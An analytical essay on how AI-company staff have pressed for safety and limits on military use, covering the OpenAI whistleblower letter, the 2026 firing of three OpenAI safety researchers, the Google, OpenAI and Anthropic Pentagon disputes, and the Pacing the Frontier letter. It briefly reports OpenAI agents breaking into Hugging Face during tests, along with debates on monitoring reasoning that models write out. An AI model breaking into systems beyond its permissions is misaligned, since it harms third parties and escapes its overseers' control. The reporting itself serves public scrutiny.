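Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that in June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to developers of advanced AI. Four of them were current OpenAI staff who withheld their names. The group asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board and regulators, and to support open criticism. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that they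 also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

They made no threats, but they had the backing of Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in the field. Platformer complained that they called the company reckless but offered few details. That criticism is fair, but their confidentiality agreements covered the details. OpenAI had set up a safety and security committee the week before, and VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* pointed out that its members included many of the company's sitting directors.

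Anonymous whistleblowers then took the complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and five senators, led by Brian Schatz, demanded information about OpenAI's employee agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. In their letter, which Schatz's office published, the senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether it did the same.

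By June 2025, OpenAI had published a policy on raising concerns, and senators had introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. That September, California passed a law giving them some protections. OpenAI did not agree to the signatories' boldest request, for a right to publish confidential information as a last resort.

In 2025, OpenAI planned to free its business from the non-profit's control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes how former staff and a group of independent experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. Former staff could no longer withhold their labour, so they turned to officials who could make the plan very hard to carry out. OpenAI announced in May that the non-profit would keep control, and completed a revised restructuring in October. Many other groups had also lobbied against the original plan, so the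 former employees can claim only part of the credit.

### A closed team and an ignored warning

In September 2024 OpenAI created a small Mission Alignment team, led by the researcher Joshua Achiam, to promote the company's mission among staff and the public. It reportedly closed the team in February 2026, moved its half-dozen members to other work and made Achiam its chief futurist. He left in July. If anyone objected to the closure, they seem to have done so privately, so the episode doesn't show how much leverage staff have.

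Months before July 2026, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin cites a letter from twenty House Democrats, which cites The New York Times. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI said that when it ran new monitors on a replay of the incident, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

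If the account is right, these two did what incrementalists recommend. They raised a specific and fixable problem in private, and they were correct. But they had no way to make going ahead worse for the executives than a delay. The new monitors came only after the accident.

### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently.

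The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, also published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the chain of thought, the working a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Staff can read it and sometimes catch a model planning to misbehave. In the summer of 2026, employees of several companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni then helped write a similar proposal and discussed it with a director and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it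 with Greenblatt, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Meanwhile, staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. In a letter published by his office in September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI may have limited the audit.

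On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source, and investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

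OpenAI says the employees it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR's report, carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings.

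The three call the reasons a pretext. All of them deny giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Wang says OpenAI blamed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman then told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

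The timing fits both accounts. The employees who talked most to outside safety groups were obvious suspects in a leak about monitoring, and they were also pressing hardest for outside access. OpenAI could settle much of the question by naming the kind of information involved. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of that week, quotes Achiam asking for this. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he thought whether such a damaging step was justified depended crucially on the type of information. The company may have legal reasons for saying little. Balesni also allowed for an innocent explanation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

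Whatever the reason, these three hadn't behaved like a faction that refuses incremental commitments. They had drafted proposals, lobbied a director and taken part in an audit that Korbak thought was too narrow. Even their letter after the dismissals was mild, asking OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning readable and let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers under clear rules. A research leader told employees that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

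### What the assessors got

On 12 September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell well short of the pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, the company limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed.

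Apollo's terms matter most to worried staff. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. An employee who tells Apollo about a danger therefore still needs OpenAI to confirm it, or has to point to evidence that Apollo can check.

All three dismissed researchers objected that OpenAI was backing away from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, he watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised it. The House Democrats had asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to say whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

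### Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned at about the same time as the dismissals, after three and a half years at OpenAI. 爱范儿 reports that he had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticized the company's culture. He thought it relied on trial and error, which guaranteed periodic failures that would grow with the models. He had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

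Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes two demands he made. AI companies should draw on the safety expertise of other fields, and before they build significantly more capable systems they need new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is looking. The second demand is close to a non-negotiable standard, but he published it after his job had ended, so he could not threaten to resign over it.

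Robinson wrote that perhaps he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture. But he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He concluded that much of the pressure for safety had to come from outside. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening security and monitoring, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. Some readers focused more on his shares than on his argument, and wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they had sold.

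### Whether to speak in public

Robinson published his criticism only after leaving. Bagiński and Buteau wanted safety researchers to speak out while they still had jobs, and the discussion under their 2025 post shows what people inside the companies disagree about.

Neel Nanda thought the gains would be small, because famous scientists such as Hinton had already raised the alarm. He thought that even if half of all safety staff asked for a shutdown, the rest would disagree, and politicians would hear conflicting messages. The harms seemed more definite to him. Senior executives might come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers, which would make it harder for colleagues to win over a particular executive. He was sure this had already happened to some extent, because leaders elsewhere had watched OpenAI's repeated safety exoduses and what looked to them like an attempted coup.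 This is the harmful version of the radical flank effect, though the evidence is one well-placed person's impression.

Nate Soares had heard from several elected officials who noticed that company researchers never asked governments to shut down all AI companies, including their own. He suggested that a researcher mention, in a friendly aside, that stopping would be better than the present course. If her employer objected, she could argue the point and learn whether it would let her state a common view plainly. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recommended looking for things to say that a company could not punish without acting unjustly, so that even the punishment would help the cause.

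He also thought quiet influence had failed before. He argued that the insider approach in Washington had been overtaken once ChatGPT changed what people were willing to say. Another participant replied that ChatGPT had changed minds by showing what AI could do, so the change was not evidence that a few people brave enough to speak out could have the same effect.

Nanda wasn't worried about companies dismissing people for their opinions, because doing so would risk creating a martyr. Someone replied that companies make tactical mistakes. The October dismissals are ambiguous evidence on this point. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi collected earlier public posts by the three. Balesni had written, as an OpenAI employee, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to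 say so. If OpenAI's account is true, their candour had nothing to do with their dismissal. The dismissals did produce something like martyrs, since members of Congress took up their case within weeks. But the three were dismissed even though they had followed Nanda's advice to write internal proposals and seek out senior people.

### What the departures did to those who stayed

Hirschman worried that the best critics leave first and the rest fall silent. OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to fit this pattern, at least at first. Ten researchers and policy staff contributed to the team's December 2023 announcement of a grants programme, and Transformer found three of them still at the company five months later. OpenAI lost the most prominent defenders of its promise to give the team computing power.

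But Leike had failed to get that computing power while he still ran the team, so his departure can't have caused the failure. He and Robinson both describe having little influence over the company's priorities before they left, so their staying probably wouldn't have strengthened anyone else.

OpenAI also kept hiring. Balesni and Korbak arrived after the 2024 exits and soon became central to its monitoring work. Kokotajlo's departure plainly helped those who remained. Once he had given up his shares and the exit terms had become a scandal, every other employee could leave and criticise the company afterwards at a lower financial cost. In the exit and voice game, this raises the value of leaving and so makes a protest more credible.

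Dismissals may do more damage than resignations because they frighten other staff. Korbak, who is not a neutral source, said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Zvi noticed that nobody still at OpenAI had commented, but they could be silent because they are afraid or because they think the company was right. An anonymous survey could show which, and so could comparing how often staff approached outside assessors before and after October.

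### Why the 2023 letter worked

The 2023 signatories had no more formal power than later safety protesters, and the board could legally have ignored them. But doing so would have left it in charge of an almost empty company, and Microsoft's offer meant that nobody had to look for a job alone.

Employees and investors also had financial reasons to want Altman back. Employees had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Employees who demand a halt to training are in the opposite position, because they are asking colleagues and investors to lose money, and a rival that hired them would want them to train models.

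Signing the letter was also safe. Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive, signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman and said he regretted it. Once a few hundred employees had signed, refusing was probably riskier than signing. By contrast, safety staff who object to a launch face opposition from their managers from the start, and nobody can tell in advance how many others would join them.

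Some of the signatories may have been bluffing. Business Insider later reported that many employees did not want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. But so many had signed that this hardly mattered. If only half had meant it, OpenAI would still have lost more than 350 people in a week, whereas a company whose dozen safety researchers threatened to resign would lose only six if half were bluffing.

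The 2023 signatories also settled for less than they had asked for. They had demanded that every director resign, but Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat. Altman returned without a board seat and agreed to an investigation. The signatories stayed because they had won the part they cared about, which was Altman's return.

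## Staff demands for limits on military use

The OpenAI employees who wanted Altman back knew within days that they had won. Staff who ask their company to stay out of a certain kind of military work can also expect a clear answer, at least at first, because the company either signs the contract or turns it down. Google employees won such a demand in 2018 and lost a similar one in 2026. Anthropic's staff didn't have to make one because the company's leadership refused the Pentagon itself.

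### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began supplying software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review. Most employees learned of the contract early in 2018, and many feared the military would use the software to choose targets for drone strikes.

Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel a military contract and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 employees signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would let the contract expire the following March. A week later it published principles for its work on AI.

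Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in 2026, quotes those principles in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Google promised not to build AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people or directly help injure them, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The principles didn't rule out all warfare technology, and Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. In October 2018, it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications.

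A dozen resignations couldn't have hurt a company with about 85,000 employees. The signatures were probably more worrying, since they came from about one employee in 20 at a time when every large technology company was competing for AI specialists. Google also had little to lose by giving in. An executive told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, though leaked emails suggested it might grow to $250 million a year. The Pentagon didn't threaten to punish Google for leaving Maven, and the programme continued with other contractors.

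### What kept the weapons pledge in place

Google kept the ban for six years and eight months. On 4 February 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. The post presented the change as a response to global competition over AI and said that democracies should lead AI development. Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 under an agreement that, by his account, kept its technology out of military and intelligence work. Yet in an interview after the update, he said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Google now asks whether the benefits of a project substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that a principle must rule something out in advance, so that nobody can argue around it later.

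The ban may have lasted partly because it cost Google little. In 2022, with the ban in force, the company won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion across four suppliers. Google may also have kept the ban for fear of another staff revolt, but it had less reason to fear one by 2025. It laid off 12,000 people in 2023, and in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month, nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked the company to end its military contracts. Time magazine reported that summer that they had received no meaningful response.

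Google's rivals had also become more open to military work. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and that November both Meta and Anthropic made their models available for American defence work. Then Donald Trump returned to the presidency, about two weeks before Google changed its principles. If staff pressure alone had kept Google's ban in place, the company might have dropped it soon after the layoffs. If rivals' restraint alone had kept it in place, Google might have dropped it in early 2024. The change of government fits the date best, but staff pressure and rivals' restraint had also weakened by then, so the timing can't show which of the three changes mattered most.

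### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic worked closely with the American military before their dispute. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court petition in which Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a person deciding that it should.

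Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February 2026 to give up those two restrictions as well. The day before the deadline, its chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

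Anthropic had conceded nearly everything and then refused to go further, much as Joschka Fischer did over the plutonium plant. Its objection to autonomous weapons also depended on the state of the technology, since Amodei argued that present AI systems weren't reliable enough for them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes much wider restrictions. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC in November that Anthropic bars the military from using its software to manage battles or develop weapons. That conflicts with the account in Anthropic's petition.

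The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. Hegseth had first claimed that military contractors would have to stop using Claude altogether. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the official letter covered only contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon and left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

### Who did the refusing at Anthropic

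Anthropic employees who opposed the two uses were agreeing with their chief executive, as were those who later signed Pacing the Frontier, so their support is little evidence of what staff can force a company to do. No staff ultimatum at Anthropic has become public, but employees could still have influenced the decision without saying anything. In the exit and voice game, leaders who depend on people who would leave avoid provoking them, and Amodei may have expected resignations if he gave in.

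Another possible explanation is Anthropic's legal structure. In a comment on Turner's essay about leaving Google, a reader who had expected Anthropic to give way wondered what made it different. Someone replied that the company is allowed to put its mission ahead of profit and that independent trustees have the final say. This overstates the trustees' power, which is mainly over who sits on the board. Two days before Amodei's statement, the same structure had also allowed Anthropic to withdraw its promise to pause.

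The two promises put different burdens on the company. A long pause would have stopped Anthropic from building its next models while rivals built theirs. Refusing two uses risked losing a customer but let the company keep training. The Pentagon's threats made the refusal much riskier than the size of the contract suggests, and Amodei knew of them when he refused. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report, cites Anthropic's estimate that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. No court has tested that figure, and investors still put $81.3 billion into the company when it listed on the stock market in November.

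### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March, along with Trump's order that the whole federal government stop using Claude, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported. In her final ruling in August, she found that the government couldn't impose sweeping penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

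On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that a supply chain risk under the law in question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would fail to do something the military needed.

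The Pentagon needed only one valid designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors using Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins its challenge. The firm notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery. But the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

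Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael said the same day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for war activities.

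If the September ruling stands, other companies that build a limit on military use into a model risk the same penalty as Anthropic. Employees who ask for such a limit are therefore asking their employer to take a greater risk than the Maven protesters asked of Google.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

On 26 February, the day Amodei refused, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They believed the Pentagon was telling each company that the others would give in. *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic's Pentagon stand in open letter* quotes the letter as saying that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

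The letter's reasoning is similar to that of the conditional pledge, but the letter's signers did not promise to do anything if the companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. Over 300 Google employees and over 60 OpenAI employees signed it before the deadline. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March.

OpenAI's leadership seemed to agree with the letter. On the day of the deadline, Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, meaning the uses it would never allow. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic's red lines*, which retells a report in The Atlantic, says Altman was already negotiating while he publicly backed those red lines.

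### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but the models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This ban is weaker than Anthropic's because it applies only where the government already requires human control. If Pentagon policy allowed a drone to attack without human approval, only Anthropic's ban would still forbid the use.

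OpenAI relies on other safeguards to prevent such uses. It provides its models only through the cloud, controls the safety systems around them and involves staff with security clearances. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't cover. That argument is less convincing for weapons that stay connected to a data centre, or for targets that a model selects before an attack.

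On 2 March OpenAI added stronger terms on surveillance to its Pentagon contract. The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new wording bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, even with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

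Nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed the letter by then, so their protest may have contributed to the change. OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. The Pentagon had already told OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan to use the models for that purpose, so it gave up little by accepting the extra wording. The clause on weapons, where the Pentagon wanted to keep its freedom, did not change.

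At least one employee left over the deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since 2024, objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to lethal autonomy without human authorisation. Employees of rival companies supported Anthropic's lawsuit by signing an amicus brief, in which outsiders offer a court their views on a case.

### The case for accepting the terms

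OpenAI defended the agreement, saying that the military needed powerful AI against adversaries that were adopting it, and that a deal could calm the conflict between the government and the AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to settle its dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that it shouldn't designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

OpenAI also claimed that its agreement protected the red lines better than Anthropic's original contract had. A prohibition does little if nobody can see what the customer is doing, and OpenAI can run programs that detect forbidden uses and have researchers with security clearances watch for problems. This is an incrementalist's argument, because it assumes that influencing a military project from inside is worth more than refusing and leaving the work to someone else. Its value depends on how much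 of the classified work those researchers can see and whether OpenAI would end the contract over a violation.

Jeremy Lewin, an American official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise Anthropic was offered and rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic had been unable to reach the same deal.

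### Turner's campaign at Google

Turner tried to keep Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms, and his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* is the most detailed employee account of any of these disputes. He began in January by opposing Google's sales to American immigration agencies and widened his campaign when the Pentagon pressured Anthropic. He thought Google would ignore the resignations of 100 ordinary engineers but might listen if a few people it couldn't replace were ready to leave. His plan eventually depended on one person, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models.

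He did not build a larger group because he thought that if several senior people threatened to resign together, Google could offer each of them a large bonus to stay. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could achieve anything. Dean had also signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner reasoned that staying at Google after such a deal would break that pledge.

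Turner gathered about 250 signatures on an internal petition to show Dean that he had support. He later regretted that it asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans, because he had given up part of what he wanted before negotiations began. He also persuaded Dean to sign the amicus brief for Anthropic. On 18 March The New York Times reported that this brief and Google's withdrawal from the Maven military contract in 2018 had made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on the company. They were reluctant even though Google had since dropped the pledge that came out of the Maven protest.

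Turner also took vacation days to write a 25-page proposal, with help from experts in military and surveillance law. It was meant to rule out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allow uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on contracts:

- Google Cloud, the division that sells these services, would hold two of its seven seats, and members would not judge their own deals.
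- The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days.
- If leadership overruled it, a yearly report would tell all of Google's AI staff.
- Leadership would have to give notice before closing the body and disclose any breaches it had left unresolved.

Turner included some less important terms so that Google would have something to bargain away. He had lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it. They passed him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he wouldn't hear back for months. The senior staff never gave him an answer.

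Turner had no more success outside the company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, told him at a conference that he would try to organise a public statement. The association Russell chaired promised to poll its members, but according to Turner, neither the poll nor the statement happened.

### Google signs

On 27 April Google signed an agreement for classified military use of its AI. Hours earlier, more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Turner signed their letter, though he thought it drew the line in the wrong place. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept full discretion over its own. Turner wrote that Google couldn't veto any use and that the contract's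 wording, that the military "should not" use the models in certain ways, wasn't binding.

Managers had told Turner for weeks that leadership cared about these issues and would never sign such a deal. Some had also reassured him that the military could only send requests to Google's models and wouldn't receive the models. He suspected that Google would install servers inside an isolated military network, where the company couldn't see the requests.

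Hassabis had given a broader defence of staying involved. After failing to win DeepMind a more independent structure within Google, he decided that trust and a role in decisions would do more for safety than a governance board, which he thought "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Turner answered that a person in that role faces the same crunch with more to lose and less scrutiny. He asked what Hassabis had achieved there if he couldn't get one binding term into this contract. Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but Google's staff have no way to check.

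Turner left on 9 June without another job. Turner knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who told a reporter he was "incredibly ashamed", was still at the company when Turner wrote. Dean left in August, which Turner welcomed as honouring the 2018 pledge, but no public information ties the departure to the contract.

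Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least one binding term. Dean may also have made the threat, and Google's leadership may have feared the government more than losing him. Turner had warned colleagues about that fear, pointing to Google's government contracts and antitrust cases. He had also told Google's lawyers that if the threat against Anthropic succeeded, the Pentagon could use it on Google next.

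He concluded that society can't rely on people with ethical commitments to stand firm, and that it needs binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly close, and eventually laws. His own case supports part of this, since Google's voluntary principles hadn't lasted. But a binding contract may not be enough either, since the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove restrictions already in its contract. The proposed review body would also have relied at first on a chief scientist who left within months, although Turner had designed it to need him only until he had appointed its members.

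Auditors would face the same secrecy problem as Google's engineers. A refusal to sign a contract is easy to verify, but once a model is running on a classified network, outsiders can't see whether the military obeys the limits on its use. Turner says that even Amodei doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

### Why Maven was easier to win

Only the 2018 protest won both a cancelled contract and a lasting policy.

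| Demand | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Google should leave Project Maven (2018) | Google let the contract expire | Google never renewed it |
| Google should never build warfare technology (2018) | Google adopted a narrower ban on weapons and some surveillance | June 2018 to February 2025 |
| Google and OpenAI should refuse two military uses (February 2026) | Both signed contracts, and OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms | OpenAI signed after one day, Google after two months |
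| Google should refuse classified work (April 2026) | Google signed within hours | Never met |

Google's two-month delay may not have been a concession to staff. The company was still negotiating, and the Pentagon had doubts of its own. Turner mentions one later success, when an ethics review led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract, but that was an obvious weapons project, much like the ones the old principles had ruled out.

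The 2026 protest was also much smaller. About 600 people signed, roughly one in 300 employees at Google's parent company, compared with one in 20 in 2018. That could mean fewer people objected, or that more were afraid to sign after the dismissals of 2024. Either would have made the protest easier for leadership to ignore.

Google also had more to fear from the government, and its refusal was less likely to stop the work. By May, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). Turner agreed that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and turned to other suppliers, but thought Google's refusal could have encouraged the rest of the industry to resist. Anthropic faced the same government and many of the same competitors, so government pressure and competition cannot fully explain why Google signed. The clearest difference is that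 Anthropic's chief executive was willing to accept the penalty, and Google's employees could not make Pichai do so.

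## The 2026 dispute over stopping training

Staff who opposed military contracts objected to particular uses of AI, but other employees of the same companies asked whether anyone should be training more powerful models at all. In July 2026, more than a thousand of this second group signed a request mild enough that executives signed it too. By November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly wanted all training of new models to stop.

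### A letter for executives and alarmed staff

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

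The signatories endorsed preparing for a slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was one reason so many people could sign, since they didn't have to agree that the time for a slowdown had come. The letter used the word "pacing", which sounds less drastic than a pause or a shutdown, and didn't spell out how AI might kill people. Both people who wanted a halt the next day and people who doubted that a slowdown would ever be necessary could sign.

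The signatories' comments were just as varied. Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who avoids capabilities work, described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it if they are to survive. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be needed, but thought having no plan for one would be negligent. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

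Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed it within about a day. OpenAI wrote that AI progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it. That statement did not commit the company to doing anything now.

*AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reported about a thousand signatories on the first day. The letter's website listed 1,171 on 29 July, and Zvi reported 1,224 at about the same time. He also quoted Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatories by its employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and Trask counted names by searching the website's text.

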